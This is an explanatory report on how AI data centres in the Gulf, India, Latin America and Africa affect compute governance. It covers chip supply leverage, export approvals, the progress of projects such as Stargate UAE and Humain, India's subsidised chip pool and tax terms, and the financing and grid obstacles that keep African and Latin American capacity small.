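# AI data centres outside the established AI powers, and what they do to compute governance

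## What compute governance is and why location matters to it

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" is short for computing capacity, which people measure in chips, arithmetic operations, or the electrical power of the site that houses the machines. A government that wants to influence who builds powerful AI systems, and how, can try to control or monitor the chips and data centres. Doing the same for data and algorithms, the other technical ingredients of AI, is much harder because anyone who has them can copy them.

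Until recently, a regulator who took this approach had few places to look, because most of the hardware was in the United States and much of the rest was in China. Companies are now also building AI data centres in the Gulf, India, Latin America and Africa, mostly with US-designed chips and often with a US company running the site. Each new country adds another government with its own police, courts, power grid and foreign policy. How much that matters depends on which parts of compute governance rely on location.

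### What an AI data centre contains

A data centre is an industrial building, or a campus of them, full of computers. An AI data centre differs from an ordinary one mainly in its AI chips, which are processors made for training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. Servers hold the chips, and fast networking connects the servers into a cluster that can work as a single machine. Power equipment and cooling take up much of the remaining space and a good part of the budget. An eight-chip Nvidia system draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. These figures come from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, universities and think tanks.

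Engineers use three standard measures to describe a data centre's electricity and water use. IT load is the power that the computers alone draw. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use, so at a PUE of 1.3, cooling and other overheads add 30% to the computers' use. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water the site uses for each kilowatt-hour its computers use.

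Several firms often share one site. *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a study from the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, describes the common pattern. Colocation providers such as Equinix acquire the land, secure the power permits and put up the building. Hyperscalers, which are very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, then lease the space and install their own hardware. The operator is the company that runs the data centre or sells cloud services from it. The host state is the country where the building stands, and the home state is the country where the operator, or its ultimate parent company, is headquartered.

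Training creates a model. Chips pass huge amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and correct the weights a little after each pass. The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests.

Training has favoured large single sites because the chips must communicate often. Usually, each group of chips processes its own slice of the data, and then all the groups pool their corrections to the model before the next step can start. A big run repeats this many thousands of times, and slow links leave expensive chips idle. Sastry and colleagues say this is why developers keep their clusters in one place.

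Inference is easier than training to spread across many sites, because one copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips and each user's request is independent of the others. In total, though, inference uses more compute than training. Sastry and colleagues cite company estimates that inference made up 60% of machine-learning energy use at Google in 2019–2021 and about 90% of the workload at Amazon's cloud business. Its share is still growing. *AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that capacity for agentic inference (the long chains of model calls that AI agents make) grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. This shift probably helps countries that would have struggled to attract a frontier training run. Their sites don't necessarily matter less to governance, since much of the hardware that serves users can also train models.

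### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue for governing AI through compute because compute is detectable, excludable (its holder can keep others from using it), quantifiable, and produced by a concentrated supply chain. Their paper predates most of the data centre construction in the Gulf and India, and some of these properties hold less well than others when the hardware moves abroad.

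Supply chain concentration is the feature of compute that changes least when data centres are built in new countries. A handful of firms dominate chip design, fabrication, and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A single foundry in Taiwan still makes the chips that provide almost all of the computing power behind current models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A data centre in Kenya and one in Texas therefore wait for chips from the same suppliers, and the wait has grown longer. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the build-out and concludes that scarcity gives the United States more leverage. That leverage works while chips are on order, but is much weaker once they are installed, when the supplier is left with repairs, software support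 and the prospect of the next sale.

Quantifiability also travels well, at least on paper. A chip has a known speed, so a count of chips puts a ceiling on what a cluster can do. Take the 20,000 H100s again. Each performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If the cluster keeps up 40% of that for 90 days, it completes

20,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

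Laws that set thresholds for training runs depend on this kind of arithmetic. US export rules use a related measure for single chips, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The arithmetic is the same in every country, but somebody has to check the inputs. Verification, meaning checking that a party to a rule or agreement is keeping to it, may require a person to enter the data centre and count the chips, and the host state decides who may enter.

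Large AI data centres are only partly detectable. A site costs up to several billion dollars, goes through a complicated permitting process and covers an area of up to several football fields. Few existed when Sastry and colleagues wrote; they cite an estimate of around 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023. Satellites can photograph these sites in any country. But Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial plant, and that training spread thinly over many sites would be harder to spot. They add that finding a building does not reveal which models run inside it. To learn that, a regulator needs the owner's records. The host state's agencies hold the permit files and grid connection records. A foreign government may not be able to get any of these documents.

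Excludability depends on location most of all. Two users cannot have the same processing time on the same chip, and anyone who wants to use a chip must either possess it or rent it from someone who does, usually over a network and possibly from another country. Whoever possesses the chip can shut a user out, most crudely by unplugging the network cable or the power. There is no comparable way to shut people out of an idea. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. The state whose police can enter the building ultimately decides who possesses the chip. A US court order to cut off a customer works in Virginia because US marshals can enforce it. At a site in another country, the same order works only if the operator obeys and the host state allows it to.

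### Three handles on a site

A government can gain some control over a data centre through the territory it stands on, the nationality of its operator, or the supply of its chips. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a study from the University of Oxford and Aalto University, divides "compute sovereignty" in nearly the same way: how much AI compute a country has on its territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the chip vendors. The study covered nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the compute resources were concentrated in a few regions and among a handful of providers, and ran almost entirely on a single maker's chips.

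*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) applies two old principles of international law to data centres. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct within its borders. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. The nationality principle would cover a good deal of compute, since US companies operate an estimated 48% of data-centre projects outside the United States, weighted by investment value.

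A government can exert a different kind of control over the supply of chips, because it can attach conditions before they ship. An export licence is permission to ship a controlled item to a given country or buyer, or for a given use. Diversion is the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country that the licence or rule does not allow.

A government can have leverage over a data centre through its territory, its operator and its chip supply. The United States has all three kinds of leverage over data centres in Virginia. At a Gulf campus where a US cloud company runs Nvidia chips, the host state has leverage through territory, and the United States has it through the operator and the chip supply. If a local firm ran the same campus, the United States would have leverage only through the chip supply, and if that firm bought from Huawei instead, the United States would have none. Governments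 use the term "sovereign compute" for compute that a state treats as under its own control, and they sometimes apply it to sites where their only leverage is territorial.

A government can also have some leverage over AI compute without controlling it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps the supply chain for 47 countries and territories, separating where firms are headquartered from where the activity takes place. Switzerland has nine positions in the chain through its companies and one on its territory, while Vietnam has one through its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov note that neither kind of connection is enough to establish government control. Richardson and colleagues make the same point about legal claims. Several governments may assert jurisdiction over one data centre, and which one prevails depends on enforcement power, the company's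 cooperation and existing agreements.

### Where compute stands now

The United States is far ahead in AI compute, and its lead is growing. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Everywhere else, including Europe and Japan, has roughly 18%. These figures, from October 2026, are based largely on customs records, which are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. A Taiwanese news report on the same release, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), adds that the US took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026.

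This is compatible with a building boom in the Gulf and India because total computing capacity is growing so fast. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a region can double its compute in a year and still lose share. More countries now have large data centres, but so far compute remains concentrated in the same places.

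AI compute is distributed differently by owner than by location. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership doesn't reliably show who uses the compute, because most frontier AI developers rent the chips they train and run their models on.

Much of the disagreement between published rankings comes from what they count. Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm that Richardson and colleagues cite, gave the United States 54% of the world's compute capacity in 2025, well below Epoch AI's 72%. Counting buildings gives a small server hall the same weight as a giant campus. Measuring megawatts is better, but it includes ordinary web hosting and gives an old, inefficient chip as much weight as a new one that does several times the work. Counting chips also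 ignores differences in performance. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, according to 何's report, because it relies on weaker chips.

Epoch AI converts every chip into H100-equivalents, using the chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic. This ignores memory and networking, which matter a great deal for inference, and Epoch AI warns that the unit does not perfectly reflect real-world performance. Its *AI chip sales* also notes that delivered chips may wait some time to be installed. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data on clusters as lower bounds because China discloses so little.

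Dollar figures are the easiest to find and perhaps the most misleading. Projects are announced years before construction, and some are never built. Because labour and shipping costs differ between countries and big buyers get discounts, Richardson and colleagues call their own investment-weighted figures a rough estimate. Aykut and colleagues report that emerging markets account for about 40% of announced cross-border data-centre projects, while advanced economies receive most of the investment. Electricity use gives a less inflated picture. In the International Energy Agency figures that Aykut and colleagues reproduce, the United States, China and Europe consume about 85% of the electricity used by data centres of all kinds. Data centres in Central and South America, the Middle East and Africa each used less than 2 terawatt-hours in 2024, out of a world total of 416.

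Counting planned data centres can greatly inflate estimates of a country's compute. A ranking on the data site Voronoi puts the United Arab Emirates second in the world, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents, and Saudi Arabia third, with over 7 million. But it lists only about 188,000 chips for the UAE, so each would have to do the work of about 120 H100s, and no chip on the market does that. The ranking also gives the United States 39.6 million H100-equivalents, although the entire world had a little over 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The larger figures presumably include campuses that so far exist mostly as announcements.

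The United States and China are the established AI powers on nearly every measure of what already exists. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026) reports that people in nearly 150 countries use AI, but these two countries largely control the infrastructure. The other countries that matter most here are the Gulf states, India, and those of Latin America and Africa. Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan fit neither group well, since they have less compute than the two leaders but hold important positions in technology or chip supply.

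Whether the rich Gulf states count as "outside" the established AI powers is contested. Aykut and colleagues discuss the UAE among emerging-market hosts, but their table shows that Emirati investors announced $75 billion of data-centre projects abroad between 2016 and September 2025, while the whole Middle East attracted about $29 billion. The UAE finances data centres in France and the United States, so it is hardly marginal to the industry. But it depends on US-designed chips and on American permission to import them, and in that respect it is closer to India or Brazil than to China.

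## Data centres in the Gulf and India

One of the largest AI data-centre projects outside the United States, in Abu Dhabi, has a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW). In December 2026 the site had two finished buildings with room for 200 megawatts (MW), 4% of the plan, and engineers were still testing them. Such gaps between planned and finished capacity are common in the Gulf and India, so a project's planned size is of little use without information about its stage of development.

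### From announcement to running chips

Presidents Donald Trump and Mohamed bin Zayed attended the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi site, called the UAE–US AI Campus, in May 2025. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) describes the lead company, G42, as an AI firm controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and Mohamed bin Zayed's brother. The first large part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is developing with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. G42's subsidiary Khazna constructs the buildings.

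Reuters puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in its directory of large data centres, estimates $37.9 billion, including $7.6 billion for the first 200 MW, or about $38 million per megawatt. Most of that goes on chips and servers rather than buildings. In many countries, lenders and infrastructure funds would not commit such sums until a big tenant had signed. G42 could start sooner because Abu Dhabi backs it. Reuters reports that, in return for access to Nvidia chips, the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's US data centres and to cut its AI ties with China.

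Land was easy to obtain for the campus, which is planned to cover 10 square miles. Epoch AI's satellite record shows builders clearing ground for the first two buildings by 9 June 2025, less than a month after the unveiling. Choosing a site is harder elsewhere. *The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale* (Heyes, 2026) lists what a very large data centre needs: reliable energy, water or some other means of cooling, fast fibre connections, and a lot of land with a low risk of natural disasters. These needs conflict, because remote land is often cheaper and easier to get permits for, but somebody has to pay for new power lines and cables to reach it.

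Heyes calls energy the primary driver. A power contract commits a utility to deliver a given number of megawatts by a given date, and a developer without one cannot run its data centre. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, cites an International Energy Agency estimate that grid constraints could delay about 20% of planned data centres. In Abu Dhabi the state controls the fuel and the utilities and also backs the developer, so it can settle much of the contract internally, but it still has to generate the electricity. The campus is due to run on a mix of nuclear, solar and gas, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). At full size it could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current power demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage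 faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

A shortage of chips can delay a project that has everything else. Epoch AI expects the first two buildings to hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s. The site will use Nvidia's GB300 chips, which each do roughly 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the buildings need about 100,000 of them, each drawing about 2 kilowatts. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the export of up to 35,000 chips to G42, enough to fill about a third of the two buildings. Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon* cites a UAE statement that the first batch had arrived by about May 2026.

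Epoch AI also cites reported agreements under which G42 or Oracle could acquire 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year. If each chip drew as much power as a GB300, that would fill one pair of buildings a year, and the full 5 GW would take 25 years. Later chips will each draw more power, which shortens that time. Washington relaxed its restrictions on the UAE in July 2026, so the limit on chips is presumably higher now. Still, the 25-year estimate shows why a 5 GW plan depends on American decisions that nobody has made yet.

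The choice of operator was part of the political bargain. According to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1*, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said at the unveiling that American companies would run the data centres and sell American-managed cloud services from them across the region. The partners named OpenAI and Oracle as the operators of Stargate UAE. Khazna is the landlord, G42 probably owns the chips, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI is the main user.

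Customers for the rest of the campus are less certain. The Commerce Department's announcement reserves the compute for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. In October 2025 a G42 executive said at a technology conference in Dubai that the company was in "deep discussions" with other US hyperscalers about the remaining 4 GW. Maccioni (2025), who reported the remark, added that American security concerns about the UAE's closeness to China had kept the two governments from finalising the campus deal. Construction had been under way for four months by then, which suggests that developers can start building well before governments agree on terms, at the risk of having no customers.

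The first working capacity is slightly behind schedule. In *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, Kamel (2025) reported that workers had already poured more than 100,000 cubic metres of concrete. The buildings were ready about a quarter later than planned, and Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported their completion on 8 December. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the facility was only then entering commissioning, when engineers test power and cooling under load before customers' work begins. Khazna's similar 100 MW building in Ajman, another emirate, ran more than a year late. Stargate UAE will therefore have taken at least 19 months from unveiling to running chips, even with a rich state behind it and two presidents at its launch.

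The next 800 MW will probably take longer than Epoch AI projects. Its central estimate has the full gigawatt running in January 2028. It expected the first two buildings to take about a year and a half each, and assumed that eight more would follow closely. Telecompaper reports that mobilisation for the next phase was just starting in December 2026. If that means the next buildings, at the same pace they would be finished in mid-2028 at the earliest. In October 2025, G42 forecast that the whole cluster would take three years (The National, *Stargate UAE progress*, 2025), and late 2028 looks more realistic.

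### The Gulf's other projects, and what follows Stargate UAE

Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plan for the Abu Dhabi campus beyond the first gigawatt after Iranian attacks on the Gulf in 2026. Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned, which is compatible with the sources' account because they also expect the first phase to go ahead. The remaining 4 GW has therefore only been announced, with no settled location and no tenant that G42 has named.

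Humain, the Saudi counterpart of G42, has larger plans but has achieved less so far. It is backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, and intends to own and run its data centres. Humain plans more than 6 GW and says the work is on schedule despite the war, according to the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). Its best-known customer is Elon Musk's AI company xAI, for which Musk announced a 500 MW site in November 2025. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that approvals and initial deployments are much smaller than these plans. On the day Humain said it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000. In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced a programme for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 MW, starting in the last quarter of the year, with large-scale deployment from mid-2027.

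Those 84 MW are about 1.4% of the 6 GW. At Abu Dhabi's $38 million per megawatt, the whole 6 GW would cost around $230 billion. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that Humain wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, which would pay for about 66 MW, or a few times as much if Humain borrows against it. The plan is still possible, but at the end of 2026 the 500 MW xAI site and nearly all of the rest count as "announced", and the Nvidia programme is in its opening phase.

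Qatar started later, in December 2025, when its sovereign fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, launched an AI company called Qai. The Canadian asset manager Brookfield agreed to a $20 billion joint venture with Qai. Qai is to own and operate compute in Qatar, but the partners also intend to invest in other countries. Even if they spent all the money in Qatar, it would buy roughly half a gigawatt of capacity at Abu Dhabi's prices. At its launch Qai had no working site and no anchor customer comparable to OpenAI or xAI, so for now it is best thought of as a financing plan.

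All three companies are vehicles for sovereign wealth, which in the UAE may also help fund the tenant, OpenAI. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that regional funds were discussing a share in a $20–30 billion financing round for the company. If they invest, Emirati money could help OpenAI pay rent to an Emirati landlord. That would make the project easier to start but harder for outsiders to judge, because a signed tenant, normally good evidence of independent demand, would be weaker evidence here.

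The Gulf projects also depend heavily on one supplier, Nvidia. When Jensen Huang lost the leadership of the company in November 2026, unsettling the region, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the deals rested on government-to-government agreements and would survive. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment also expected Nvidia to honour its contracts, though with more compliance checks and fewer showy announcements.

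### India

The Indian government began with a pool of rented chips instead of a flagship campus. Under the IndiaAI Mission, private cloud companies install the chips and the government subsidises their use by start-ups, universities and public bodies, which pay around 65 rupees (under a dollar) an hour. One official count gave 34,381 chips across 14 providers. The total had passed 38,000 by the end of 2025, and in February 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said another 20,000 would follow.

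These chips are of several makes and ages and are spread over many sites, so nobody can use them as a single machine. Even with the extra 20,000, the national pool would contain far fewer chips than the roughly 100,000 newer ones that the first two Abu Dhabi buildings can hold. These limits matter little for fine-tuning models, serving them, or training small ones in Indian languages, but they rule out a frontier training run.

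The largest provider is Yotta Data Services, an Indian company. Computer Weekly's *AI’s next compute layer is likely to come from outside Silicon Valley*, an opinion piece by the founder of an Abu Dhabi AI firm, credits Yotta with more than 16,000 H100s and over half of the mission's compute. These figures don't quite match, since 16,000 is less than half of either official total. Perhaps the share includes chips that Yotta had promised but not yet installed, or weights each chip by its computing power. The article also reports that Bhashini, the government's translation platform, left foreign hyperscalers for Yotta's cloud in February 2026 because its managers did not want to depend on infrastructure they could not govern.

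Private companies are building on a much larger scale. In October 2025 Google announced $15 billion over five years for a gigawatt-scale campus at Visakhapatnam, on the south-east coast, with the Adani group's data-centre venture and the telecoms company Airtel as partners. Google will operate the campus, mainly for its own services and its cloud customers. At Abu Dhabi's cost per megawatt, $15 billion would buy about 400 MW. Google may pay less for AI chips because it designs its own, but a full gigawatt would probably require a much lower cost per megawatt or more money than Google has announced.

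The conglomerate Reliance Industries owns and operates the data centre site at Jamnagar in Gujarat. Its main oil refinery is there, and it is adding solar power and batteries, so it can supply much of its own energy. Its chairman, Mukesh Ambani, said in February 2026 that Reliance and its telecoms arm Jio would invest 10 trillion rupees (about $110 billion) in AI over seven years, and that more than 120 MW of capacity at Jamnagar would come online in the second half of 2026. The intended customers include Indian businesses and Jio's hundreds of millions of subscribers. Because Reliance is an Indian company, the US government has leverage at Jamnagar only through the chips, whereas at Visakhapatnam it also has leverage over the operator.

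Aykut and colleagues count India, Malaysia and Brazil among the main destinations for foreign data-centre investment in emerging markets. They cite Microsoft's $17.5 billion commitment to India, which runs to 2029. Google's plan also runs to the end of the decade, so most of the foreign-run capacity is still to come. Gulf companies are investing too, and Heyes mentions G42's plan to build a supercomputer in India.

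India offers unusually generous tax terms to attract such companies. Under the 2026–27 budget, foreign cloud providers pay no corporate tax until 2047 on profits from data centres in India, provided they sell to Indian customers through a local reseller (*India Dangles Long Tax Holiday to Woo Global Cloud Giants*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). India therefore still taxes the reseller's profit when an Indian bank rents computing time, but forgoes tax on what the foreign company earns when a German customer uses the same data centre.

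The other half of the offer concerns the Indian subsidiary that often runs the data centre for its parent. The price the parent pays the subsidiary determines how much profit appears in India, and companies and tax inspectors can argue over such "transfer prices" for years. India now offers a safe harbour of 15% on costs. If a subsidiary spends $100 million on running the data centre and bills its parent $115 million, inspectors will accept the $15 million as its taxable profit. Bloomberg Government's *India Data Center Safe Harbor Shows US States Must Stop Handouts* (2026) argues that this may be the more important half of the offer, because it makes the promise workable. That seems right, since a company planning a 20-year building cares a good deal about avoiding litigation over its tax bill every few years.

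India gives up some revenue in exchange for construction, jobs and computing capacity on its soil, but it doesn't gain independence in chips. The same budget set aside 10 billion rupees (roughly $110 million) for a new round of the country's semiconductor programme, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. That amount would pay for about 3 MW of an Abu Dhabi data centre.

### What the hosts want

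Gulf governments have energy and money, and want a position in AI before demand for oil declines. Heyes argues that cheap fuel even makes up for the desert climate, because it can run the heavy cooling required. Their home markets are small. Larry Ellison of Oracle, cited by Reuters, says Stargate UAE will be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models, but the country has only around 11 million people. The campus therefore makes sense mainly as an export business. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 km, according to the Commerce Department's announcement. The Emirati pitch, as Computer Weekly describes it, is that countries that want "sovereign AI" and cannot build it can rent it from a friendly government.

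The case for building data centres in India starts with domestic demand. The country has a vast number of internet users, many languages that foreign models handle unevenly, and a large pool of software engineers, many of whom already work for the US companies now building there. Data localisation rules, which require companies to keep certain data within a country's borders, add to the pressure to build locally. Heyes points out that such rules can backfire in a small market, where a hyperscaler may stay away because a local data centre isn't worth its cost. In a market of India's size, the company usually builds. The UAE also has localisation rules, but they could hardly justify 5 GW of data centre capacity.

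These motives expose the hosts to different risks. If American tenants lost interest, a Gulf campus would have little local demand to replace them, whereas an Indian operator could sell to Indian customers, perhaps at lower prices. The Gulf has more capital to sustain it while it waits for tenants. India's foreign-run sites depend on the investment budgets of a few US companies, and in November 2026 the US president directly threatened those budgets.

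### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

At a White House press conference on 20 November 2026, Trump said that the United States would put a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reports that he presented it as a way to stay ahead of China and keep the jobs in America, and admitted he had not yet told his own officials. His one example was an unnamed company's project in Finland, where Google had announced a €13 billion investment in September. Stan (2026), in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*, found that none of the White House's releases that day set out a policy. There was no tax rate, start date or definition of "build".

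Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, suggests that uncertainty over US policy and the turmoil at Nvidia might give the Gulf's own technology companies an edge. The trade publication MEED, in *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026), instead treats Trump's remarks as an added risk to a $153 billion pipeline of projects in the region.

Taken literally, the threat to tax US companies that build abroad is bad for the Gulf. The tax would apply in Abu Dhabi as much as in Finland, and the campus in Abu Dhabi is being built for US customers. The Gulf could benefit, however, if the tax fell only on companies that construct or own data centres. At Stargate UAE, Khazna is building the data centre, G42 probably owns the chips, and OpenAI rents. A US company could avoid such a tax by leasing from G42 or Humain. That would make leasing from a Gulf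 company with its own capital more attractive than building at a site like Visakhapatnam, where Google is investing directly. Some capacity might then move to the Gulf from other foreign locations.

Such a gap would probably not last. Trump said that he wanted to keep data centres in the United States, and a tax that let companies rent the same capacity overseas would not achieve that. His administration could extend the tax to leases or approve fewer chips for export. It also has reasons to spare the Gulf, since it celebrated the Abu Dhabi campus in 2025, and a special exemption is quite possible. The Gulf would then benefit from the exemption and the political relationship behind it, while other hosts would bear the cost of the tax.

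There is better evidence that obstacles to building in the United States could move projects to the Gulf. AGSI cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and a series of Annenberg surveys in which local opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months. Imports also met 71% of US demand for large power transformers in 2023, so new restrictions on foreign grid equipment may slow construction further. CCIA, a lobby group for US technology companies, modelled a 15.6% rise in the cost of building in America. It estimated that companies would cancel, postpone beyond 2030 or move abroad about a fifth of planned AI capacity, worth some $450 billion, and it listed the Gulf among the alternatives to US sites. CCIA has an interest in a high estimate, and it does not separate the projects that would move abroad from those that would be cancelled. Still, it is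 plausible that higher costs at home would push projects abroad, although Trump's tax would counter this by making it more expensive to leave.

Companies would still build some data centres abroad even under a heavy US tax. Al-Eqtisadiah notes that developers often choose sites near users to reduce delays in tasks such as processing payments, and that US firms such as Equinix and Digital Realty already run data centres in many countries. A bank in Mumbai subject to Indian localisation rules can't move its data to Texas. The tax would instead weaken India's offer to companies serving customers abroad, since it could offset much of the tax relief India is offering until 2047. A US company serving Indian customers would have to pay the tax, withdraw, or leave the data centre to an Indian owner such as Reliance. Indian ownership would keep the chips in India but remove the American operator,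 and with it much of Washington's control over how people use them.

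## Data centres in Latin America and Africa

Africa's data centres together drew about 160 megawatts (MW) on average in 2024, less than the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi can use. Those in Central and South America drew about 190 MW. These averages follow from International Energy Agency (IEA) figures that Aykut and colleagues reproduce: 1.4 terawatt-hours (TWh) for Africa and 1.7 TWh for Central and South America, or 0.3% and 0.4% of the world total. The IEA expects both regions to roughly double their use by 2030, but their share of the world total to fall slightly. It counts Mexico in North America, so the figure for Central and South America leaves out one of Latin America's biggest markets.

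The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that data centres in Africa used less than 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity per person in 2024, the lowest of any region.

The two regions' shares of AI compute are probably even smaller, since many of their data centres do ordinary hosting. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that the Oxford study of nine cloud providers found AI data centres in only 32 countries by June 2025, with hardly any in Africa or South America. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, a directory of 75 large sites, covered North America, Europe and Asia. Epoch AI adds sites only after verifying them, so the absence of Africa and South America may partly reflect where its staff have looked.

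Between 2016 and September 2025, foreign companies announced about $49 billion of data-centre projects in Latin America and $33 billion in Africa, or 6% and 4% of the world total in Aykut and colleagues' table. Those shares are more than ten times the regions' shares of electricity use, partly because many of the projects have not opened yet.

### Why the share is small

Borrowing is more expensive in most of these countries, and AI data centres need a lot of capital up front. If two developers each borrow $1 billion and repay it over five years, roughly the useful life of AI chips, the one borrowing at 6% interest pays about $237 million a year and the one borrowing at 12% pays $277 million. At Abu Dhabi's cost per megawatt, $1 billion buys about 26 MW, which would use some 300 gigawatt-hours a year including cooling. That electricity costs $15 million at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour. Even free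 electricity would therefore offset less than half of the extra $40 million a year that the second developer pays on its loan.

Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* uses a financial model of data-centre projects and finds that the time it takes to get power affects returns most, with energy prices and tax incentives secondary. This is a problem for countries whose main selling point is cheap, clean energy, because a country can have plenty of generation and still be slow to connect a new customer. Aykut and colleagues describe weak transmission networks, little reserve capacity and frequent outages in many developing economies, citing South Africa's rolling power cuts as an example. However, the state utility, Eskom, cut power on far fewer days in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023.

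In Argentina, the energy company Pampa Energía wants to put a data centre of up to 500 MW next to its gas-fired power plant in the province of Neuquén. The company estimates that the electrical infrastructure alone would cost nearly $900 million, according to *Tech Firms Plan Billion-Dollar AI Data Centers in Patagonia* (Jungco, 2026). That is about $1.8 million per megawatt, only 5% of what Abu Dhabi pays for a finished megawatt with chips, but someone has to spend it before any tenant pays rent.

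Import duties raise the price of chips and servers, the largest item in the budget. If a megawatt of AI capacity contains $25 million of imported chips and servers, a 10% duty adds $2.5 million, more than Pampa's grid works. A government that wants data centres can remove this cost quickly, so tax relief on equipment is a common incentive.

External network links matter mainly for serving users, since a training run needs fast connections inside the building but relatively little from outside. Brazil and Kenya are well connected because undersea cables come ashore in both, while many of their neighbours depend on long overland routes. Aykut and colleagues call weak connections to homes and phones a critical bottleneck for AI use in developing countries.

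Demand for local data centres depends partly on income and partly on where companies choose to serve users from. Computer Weekly reports that about 65% of Brazilian data is stored abroad. Brazilian users can reach a chatbot in Virginia with a delay of a fraction of a second, which they hardly notice when the answer takes several seconds. Real-time speech gives companies a better reason to build nearby. Aykut and colleagues suggest that developing economies could run small models on phones and other local devices, which would bring some of the benefits of AI with much less need for large data centres.

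### Brazil

Redata, one of Brazil's two main tax incentives for data centres, suspends federal taxes on equipment, including import duty on items that no Brazilian company makes. In return, operators must use clean power and reserve part of their capacity for the domestic market. The government created Redata in September 2025 as a provisional measure, a decree that lapses within months unless Congress turns it into law, so investors couldn't count on it until Congress had voted. Computer Weekly reports a national target of up to $370 billion in data-centre investment over a decade, several times what foreign companies announced for all of Latin America in the previous decade.

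The other incentive is the export processing zone, where companies get tax relief if they sell abroad. The region's most important AI-related project is in such a zone, at the port of Pecém in the north-eastern state of Ceará, and its customer is ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. *Financiamento bilionário de data center do TikTok no CE atrasa* (Ximenes, 2026) gives the project's capacity as 300 MW and calls it ByteDance's largest outside China. ByteDance says the site will support TikTok only in markets outside the United States, Europe, China and Brazil. The tax terms help explain why Brazil is excluded. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026), the company has also held early talks about a separate site outside the port for Brazilian customers.

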